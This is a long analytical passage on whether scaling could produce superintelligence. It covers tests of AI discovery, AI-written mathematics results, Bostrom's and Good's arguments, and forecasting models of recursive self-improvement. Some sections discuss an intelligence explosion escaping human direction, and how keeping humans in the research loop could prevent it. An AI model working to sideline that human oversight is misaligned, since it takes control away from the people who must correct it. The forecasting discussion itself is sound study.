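A more direct test is to hide a discovery from a model and see whether the model can make it. Hassabis has proposed training a model only on text up to 1911 and testing whether it develops general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. In 2025, David Benrimoh and colleagues generalised the idea as the "Einstein Test", which they proposed as a test for superintelligence. An AI system gets the information available before a known breakthrough and has to reproduce the insight, or something formally equivalent.

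The cut-off date makes a large difference. Einstein published the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in 1907 and developed it further in 1911, so Hassabis's model could learn the idea from its training text. It would still have to reach curved space and time, as Einstein did in 1912. But by Zahavy's account the earlier idea was the jump, so the model could succeed without making it. Ending the training text in 1906 would test his claim more directly.

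People have started building such models. Michael Hla trained one with 3.3 billion parameters on text from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of experiments that led to modern physics. Some of its answers resembled the right ideas, such as light coming in definite amounts of energy, though Hla considered the model too small for real discovery. By choosing which experiments to describe, he also gave it much of the question. A larger model, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. That text already covers relativity and the beginnings of quantum mechanics, so Talkie would have to be tested on a later idea, such as Alan Turing's 1936 universal computing machine.

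If these models fail, that says very little about scale. Hla's has about a twentieth of the parameters of DeepMind's Chinchilla, and Talkie took about a thirtieth of Chinchilla's training compute. Making Talkie bigger wouldn't help for long, because of the shortage of old text. Using the corrected scaling formula,

loss with unlimited parameters = 1.8172 + 2085.43/(260 billion)^0.3658 ≈ 1.96

which is roughly the loss of Chinchilla itself, and nobody expected Chinchilla to rival Einstein. The constants come from modern text, so this is only a rough guide. Old books also contain scanning errors, and most of what people knew in 1911 was never printed.

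A success would tell us more, but only after a careful check. One misdated book, a later editor's preface, or extra training text written by a modern model in an old style could give the answer away. The testers also know what they're looking for. If a model produces ten thousand speculations about gravity, someone who has studied relativity can pick out the one that sounds like Einstein, but a physicist in 1911 would have had to find it without that knowledge.

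Wolf suggested using a recent discovery instead, one made after a model's training ended, so that researchers could test the largest models. In 2026, Zhong and colleagues did this with ordinary computer science papers. Wolf thinks there are only one or two breakthroughs a year, so testing models on those would be slow.

### Who chose the problems in the autumn of 2026

Open problems in mathematics are another kind of test, because a model can't have memorised their solutions. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes them as covering 372 families of related results. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

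OpenAI chose the problems. It posed about 4,000 and has not released data on which ones the model failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that the company published the results it considered significant enough. So dividing 372 by 4,000 doesn't give the model's success rate, and people also helped select the important results.

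OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. But it didn't publish the prompts, and a prompt can contain much of the strategy. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model.

Competition influenced some of the choices about which problems to attempt. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI used its model on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one.

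On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that he had called solving it his dream after graduating from Harvard. By his account, he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might work together. Late in the work, Claude made a crucial suggestion about how long a certain chain of constructions should be, and IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

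### What the checks established

Many of these proofs come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the earlier ones. When OpenAI released its manuscripts, 127 of the 372 main results had a Lean version. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) later gave the share as about 42 per cent. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

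Lean checks a proof's logic, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean code for OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

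The table shows three results that OpenAI announced on 26 October, along with the Riemann hypothesis.

| Result | Source of the question | Checks | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local smoothing conjecture, on how strongly waves focus | Christopher Sogge, 1991 | Lean | Uses a newly constructed equation |
| Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on how hard some computing problems are | Three computer scientists, decades ago | Lean | Experts are examining it |
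| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics | Part of a Millennium Prize Problem, 2000 | Five physicists are reviewing an unpublished 1,147-page proof | Builds on an existing approach |
| Riemann hypothesis | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | Lean, endorsed by two independent groups | 17 million lines of code, which no person has read in full |

### Whether the models produced new concepts

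These results count against part of Wolf's argument. Most experts believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and hundreds of papers assumed it. Pagel describes two similar cases from earlier in the year, in which AI helped disprove the Erdős unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture. Mathematicians had widely expected both to be true. Training on a consensus evidently doesn't stop a model from contradicting it when a proof can settle the matter, though someone had already asked whether each conjecture was true.

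The evidence on whether machines can form new concepts is mixed. The key to the local smoothing proof was a newly constructed auxiliary equation, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site. Inventing an equation to help solve a different problem is a modest kind of concept formation. It also means asking a new question, though it serves a goal somebody else set.

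Other results owe more to existing ideas. OpenAI published ten mathematical results in August, and experts found that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, Scientific American reported. The October manuscripts included a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, said this proof combines many things that people had toyed with but perhaps lacked the courage or foresight to put together. This is the kind of recombination the optimists describe, and it achieved something Keating had never expected to see in his lifetime. His first impression was that the full Riemann proof is completely different.

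It may take years to find out how different. Pagel thinks the 17 million lines almost certainly contain new connections between branches of mathematics, or even new techniques, but nobody knows where they are. Alpöge estimates that a readable version would run to more than 250,000 pages. Like AM, Claude may have produced a valuable concept that only a mathematician who reads the proof will recognise. Or the proof may contain no such concept.

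No comparable evidence exists for new questions. In September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, warned in an open letter that using open problems to test AI models could shut down lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions. Etingof and Gerovitch are more hopeful in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026). They expect AI to uncover a great deal of very interesting mathematics, but still see judgement and vision as the mathematician's job. In *From Solving to “Digesting”* (Nautilus, 2026), a mathematician with 45 years' experience gives the example of compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets an MRI machine build an image from far fewer measurements. Its inventors had to ask whether most of the measurements were necessary, and the writer doubts that current models would have thought to ask this.

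This doubt is an opinion, and the experiments so far could hardly have tested it. OpenAI gave its model 4,000 problems and recorded the answers, so the model produced no new questions partly because it was asked for answers. A fairer test would have to look for questions like the Riemann hypothesis, which needed a new concept. Leonhard Euler had studied an infinite sum for ordinary numbers, where it is never zero. Riemann could ask where its zeros lie only after he extended it to complex numbers, which gave it zeros. Two groups confirmed the proof of his conjecture within a day of its publication, but mathematicians needed decades to find out how much depended on his question.

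## Whether scaling alone could yield superintelligence

A machine that never asks a question like Riemann's might still outdo people in most fields if it thinks fast enough, or if enough copies work together. It might also use its speed to design a successor with better judgement. How plausible this is depends on the kind of superintelligence one has in mind.

### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter on them, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is especially good at tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't do at all, much as humans can do things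 that other animals can't.

More computing power most directly allows AI systems to run faster and in greater numbers. Computer components can run ten million times faster than neurons, and copying a program takes few resources.

A speed superintelligence needs judgement as good as a person's, but no better. A good physicist whose mind ran a thousand times faster would get through forty years of work in about two weeks and choose her problems as well as she does now. A system that solves problems a thousand times faster but can't choose them is more like a very fast assistant, because it has to wait for someone to decide what it should do next.

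A collective has to divide up a problem and decide which results to follow, so at least some of its members need good judgement. Human groups also benefit from members who know different things and approach problems differently, and copies of one model lose much of that benefit. Even different models' ideas overlap a good deal. In Kanke's study, 44 per cent of the experiments that AI models proposed also appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups, which models had written after reading only the original paper. More chips can't fully replace time either, because, as Jaffe and Sherburn point out, a longer run lets a researcher learn from more rounds of results, while a bigger cluster only allows more experiments in each round.

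Of Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence, only quality superintelligence needs better judgement than people have. He thought that any of the three could eventually lead to the others, since a fast enough mind could spend thousands of years of its own time designing a better one. Better judgement could then come after speed, but only if the fast mind already knew enough about AI research to choose what to try.

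### The intelligence explosion

The classic argument that machines could improve themselves in this way comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

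Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network that learned from rewards. He made an early and very optimistic claim about scaling: if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, he thought it fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. The formula for loss implies that doubling the compute removes only about a tenth of the loss above its minimum, although a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability.

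In 1965 machines were ahead of people in speed and accuracy but behind them in imagination. I. J. Good noted, however, that much of the imagination in chess can be reduced to routine, because ideas that require imagination from an amateur are routine for a master. If research taste is similar, a system with enough experience might do routinely what looks like inspiration in people. But scientists may wait years to learn whether an idea was good, whereas chess players find out within hours.

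Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divided the argument into three premises, each of which assumes that nothing such as a war or a deliberate ban gets in the way:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

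The second premise requires an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Copying a brain neuron by neuron would not be extendible, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy is no more intelligent. Chalmers expected machine learning to be extendible in two ways, by improving the learning algorithm and by running the learning process for longer. Only the second is scaling in the strict sense. The success of larger models supports his expectation, but a method can extend well for one ability and badly for another. In DeepSeek's R1, reinforcement learning extended well for long calculations but badly for the use of concepts.

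The third premise relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He still found the thesis plausible, because small differences in design ability can have large effects. For example, Alan Turing's brain was not very different from other people's, but he helped to invent the computer.

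Chalmers showed that the argument needs one ability that can improve itself, such as programming, rather than a single quantity called intelligence. The only other thing it needs is a link between that ability and the ones people care about, such as science. If the link fails, programming ability could explode while other abilities stay much the same. He called this a correlation obstacle and regarded the strength of such links as an open question.

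If AI systems became superhuman at writing and testing programs, their taste in experiments would probably improve too, because it has so far improved along with general ability. Choosing problems seems less closely tied to general ability, since the models in Hall and Myers's test improved far more at designing studies than at choosing questions.

An intelligence explosion would also involve more than scaling, because the machines would invent new methods. Scaling might only have to produce a system good enough at AI research to find whatever is still missing, such as the one or two breakthroughs that Hassabis expects. Such a system is an easier target than superintelligence, but it would need good judgement in at least one field.

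### Whether speed can replace judgement

Suppose that choosing what to do takes 20 per cent of the time in a research project. A machine does everything else 100 times faster, while people go on choosing at their usual pace. The whole project then speeds up by

1/(0.2 + 0.8/100) = 1/0.208 ≈ 4.8

If a five-year project includes one year of choosing what to ask, a machine that does the rest very quickly would cut the project to just over a year. Even an infinitely fast machine would make it only five times faster, because the choosing would still take a year. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

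The limit disappears if the machine can also choose the experiments. A machine that chooses quickly but badly would remove the delay too, but it would run the wrong experiments. Whether that matters depends on how many wrong experiments there are and how many resources each one uses.

Suppose a solution takes six steps with ten options at each, and only one path works. There are 10^6, or a million, possible paths. A researcher whose judgement narrows each step to three options has 3^6, or 729, paths left, which is about 1,400 times fewer. A machine that tries paths 100 times faster than she does would still take nearly 14 times as long to try all million.

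The advantage of judgement grows with the length of the problem. With twelve steps, the same judgement reduces the number of paths by a factor of nearly two million, while a machine that is 100 times faster can still search only 100 times as many paths in the same time. But the judgement has to be reliable. If the right option is among the researcher's three 90 per cent of the time, independently at each step, she keeps the right path through six steps only 53 per cent of the time (0.9^6), whereas an exhaustive search always includes it.

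Brute search is good enough when each check is quick. If a computer can check a path in a millisecond, it can check a million in about 17 minutes, so judgement about which paths to try adds little. If each check is a laboratory experiment that takes a week, a million paths take 19,000 years, while the 729 left after judgement narrows the search take 14 years. A thousand laboratories working in parallel would still need 19 years to test all million paths, but could test the 729 in a week.

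The check must also be accurate. If one wrong path in 10,000 passes by mistake, searching a million paths produces about 100 false successes, which someone has to sort out. Searching 729 paths would usually produce none. Checking each step separately helps even more than checking the whole path quickly, because the machine then needs at most 60 attempts, ten for each step.

These conditions hold well for computer programs with good tests and for proofs in Lean. They hold less well for drugs, because a trial takes years, and badly for choosing a research problem, because there is no agreed way to check the choice. Speed can therefore replace a lot of judgement in mathematics once someone has posed the problem, but much less in medicine.

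### Sceptics and optimists

In his 2008 essay "Thinkism", Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, gave that name to the mistake of supposing that only a lack of thinking power holds back progress. He argued that a superintelligent machine could not cure cancer just by reading and thinking, because somebody would have to run experiments on cells, animals and people, and these take time.

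Kelly is right that thinking faster doesn't make cells divide faster. But slow experiments make good judgement more valuable, because a researcher who needs half as many experiments finishes in half the time. His argument is therefore strong against speed superintelligence but weaker against quality superintelligence. Accurate simulations could also replace some experiments, though checking their accuracy also requires experiments.

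François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, disputed Good's argument in his 2017 essay "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that intelligence always depends on a particular body, environment and culture, and that most of what makes people capable lies outside their brains, in books, tools and other people. A single clever machine therefore could not set off an intelligence explosion by itself. He also pointed out that science already improves itself by discovering better instruments and methods, yet in his view its progress has been roughly linear while the resources spent on it grew exponentially.

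His first point has less force against language models, which have absorbed much of that culture. Millions of copies with tools and laboratories would also resemble a society more than a single brain. His point about science is harder to dismiss, because it suggests diminishing returns. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* reports a more extreme version, in which the number of important advances per scientist, counted from four lists, fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. That probably exaggerates the decline, because the compilers may pick a similar number of advances from each period however much was discovered.

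How much AI could help with the decline depends on its cause. The commenter blames the way science is organised, with far more published than anyone can read or use, and AI systems could presumably help with that. Another commenter, who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, thinks the easy discoveries have already been made. The first graphene experiment, which led to a Nobel Prize, needed a flake of the material and a few wires. A few years later, a publishable experiment required stacking several perfectly clean layers without letting them touch in the wrong places. If discoveries get harder in this way, faster researchers will only reach the hard ones sooner.

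Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued for years that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, because text contains too little about how the physical world behaves. He wants systems that learn to predict the world from video and other sensory data, and use those predictions to plan. His argument is against scaling today's language models, and it leaves open whether scaling a different kind of system would work.

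Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, is unimpressed by claims about AI's limitations. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), he describes the past ten years as basically one supposed limitation after another being overcome. He considers two remaining ones plausible: models don't keep learning after training, and they need far more data than people do. He expects AI to have the full range of human abilities, quite possibly within a decade.

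The failed predictions Kokotajlo recorded are a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure what the next model can't do. Predictions that models couldn't handle problems involving bears, sticks and coloured grids have already failed. But developers overcame many of the predicted limitations partly through new methods, including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so the record supports confidence in AI progress more than in scaling alone.

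### Open-ended discovery

Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a position between these camps in "Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" (2024). They argued that a superhuman system must be able to keep producing discoveries that are both new and learnable, and they defined both terms mathematically.

An observer studies the first t items that a system produces, such as proofs or designs, then tries to predict a later item T, with an error of ℓ(t, T). The series of items is novel if, for any fixed t, the expected error keeps reaching new highs as T increases. It is learnable if, for any fixed T, the expected error falls as t grows. For example, someone who stopped studying physics in 1900 would find later physics more and more surprising, but someone who kept studying could follow it.

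The noisy television fails this test because studying old static doesn't help anyone predict new static. A model trained once on a fixed collection of text fails in the opposite way, because an observer who studied it long enough would have little left to learn. Hughes and colleagues counted AlphaGo as open-ended, though only within Go, because it kept discovering new strategies by playing against itself. They considered combining large models with open-ended search a promising route to superhuman intelligence.

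If they are right, using more compute on the same text won't be enough. Using it on a system that generates and tests its own problems might be. Whether that still counts as scaling depends, as with Amodei's list, on what one includes in the basic method. But a system can be open-ended without asking worthwhile questions. A program that invented ever stranger card games, each of which people could learn, might meet the definition of open-endedness without producing a game anyone wanted to play.

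### Taste as a multiplier in forecasts

The AI Futures model is one of the few forecasts that treat judgement as a separate quantity. Its developers define superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, on virtually all mental tasks. To get there, AI first takes over all the coding at a leading company, then matches the research taste of the best human researcher, and finally improves itself without human researchers. Faster coding helps less and less, because experiments still need computing time. The AI Futures Project therefore expects better research taste to be the main driver of any intelligence explosion.

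The model multiplies taste by the rate at which a company can run experiments:

research effort = research taste × experiment rate

growth rate of S = research effort/S^β

S is software efficiency, the amount of ability developers get from a given amount of compute, and β measures how much harder improvements become as S rises. If the experiment rate stays fixed and each doubling of S multiplies taste by 2^m, the growth rate is proportional to S^(m − β). As S rises, growth therefore speeds up if m is larger than β and slows down if m is smaller.

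If m exceeds β by 0.2, each doubling of S takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take less than eight times as long as the first, although physical limits would stop the series in practice. The developers call this a taste-only singularity, because better taste drives the acceleration without more compute or faster coding. If m is 0.2 below β, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before, and progress slows unless the company adds compute.

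A small change in an uncertain number can therefore turn a slowdown into an explosion. The model's developers describe some of their values as intuitive guesses. They set the taste of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile at 3.7 times the median researcher's, and extend the same curve to AI. An AI twice as far above the median would have 3.7², or about 14, times the median researcher's taste. No one has observed a researcher with that much taste, so it is not yet known whether ideas that much better exist.

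Jaffe and Sherburn replaced one of these guesses with TasteVal's measurements of how efficiently models choose experiments. In August 2026, Kokotajlo chose parameters under which taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general ability. In TasteVal, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025. The table shows how the replacement changes the results of 10,000 simulations.

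| | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these figures naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The figures are based on the assumptions that the recent trend continues and that taste improves as fast in the work of leading AI companies as in TasteVal's small, quickly scored tasks. They are also based on the assumption that the parts of taste TasteVal doesn't measure, including the choice of problems, improve as fast as the part it does.

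The last assumption is the most doubtful, because models have done poorly on tests of choosing problems. It may matter less in AI research than elsewhere, because the general goal of making models more capable is already set and developers can measure much of their progress. But it could matter a great deal if further progress requires a new idea on the scale of the transformer, something TasteVal's tasks did not require.

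Even if every assumption holds, scaling alone doesn't produce superintelligence in the AI Futures model. The company's compute grows, but in most of the simulations better software accounts for most of the progress towards human-level AI.

### When the feedback loop sustains itself

In "The economics of recursive self-improvement" (2026), Tom Cunningham and colleagues asked when AI could speed up the improvement of algorithms by itself. More capable AI does more research, which produces better algorithms and so more capable AI. Jaffe and Sherburn report the team's condition for this loop to sustain itself, which is that each extra point on the capabilities index must increase research effort by more than 0.154 on a logarithmic scale, or about 17 per cent. Cunningham's team used speed-ups reported by AI users to estimate the actual increase at 0.09, or about 9 per cent, which is too low to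 sustain the loop.

That estimate left out research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn added it by treating better taste as extra computing power for experiments. At one doubling every 4.6 points, each point adds about 16 per cent (ln 2/4.6 ≈ 0.151 in natural log terms). With taste included, the loop sustains itself across most of the range that Cunningham's team considered plausible for the benefit of better researchers.

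This result holds only if AI directs every experiment in the laboratory and no research money goes to people. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take up more than about 30 per cent of spending. In this calculation, a fairly small human share can therefore prevent the explosion.

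Progress could still be fast without a self-sustaining loop. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. Its median prediction is that AI will do more than 99 per cent of AI research and development by late 2032. In most of its simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Its developer suspects that existing trends in compute and automation would produce extremely powerful AI even without superhuman research taste. This is the strongest argument here for something close to scaling alone, although it relies on continued progress in algorithms as well as compute.

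### What AI companies still leave to people

AI companies have handed over a good deal of research work to AI, but mostly after someone has decided what the work should be. In "Research acceleration" (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to intervene. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

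Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to an index in the company's "Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs" (September 2026). Claude led this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it, so some caution about the exact figure is warranted. A system can also lead a project that someone else chose, as a junior scientist often does.

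According to Kanke, a METR report found no sign of AI agents setting research agendas or making budget decisions at leading developers. This is only weak evidence that the agents couldn't do these jobs. A company might keep people in charge of its budget even if a machine could spend it better, because mistakes are expensive and managers have to answer for them.

Better evidence comes from giving agents a whole research question and asking experts to judge the result. Kirgis and colleagues did this in "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (July 2026), using questions from unpublished conference papers. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected the results on both questions tested. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. Kanke cites this work as showing weak judgement about when evidence is sufficient. Such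 judgement is part of experimental taste and would matter even if people chose every question.

Two case studies are too few to settle much, and both models have newer versions. But in both, people still supplied the question and decided whether the answer was good enough. If those two jobs take a fifth of a project's time, faster models can make the project at most five times faster.
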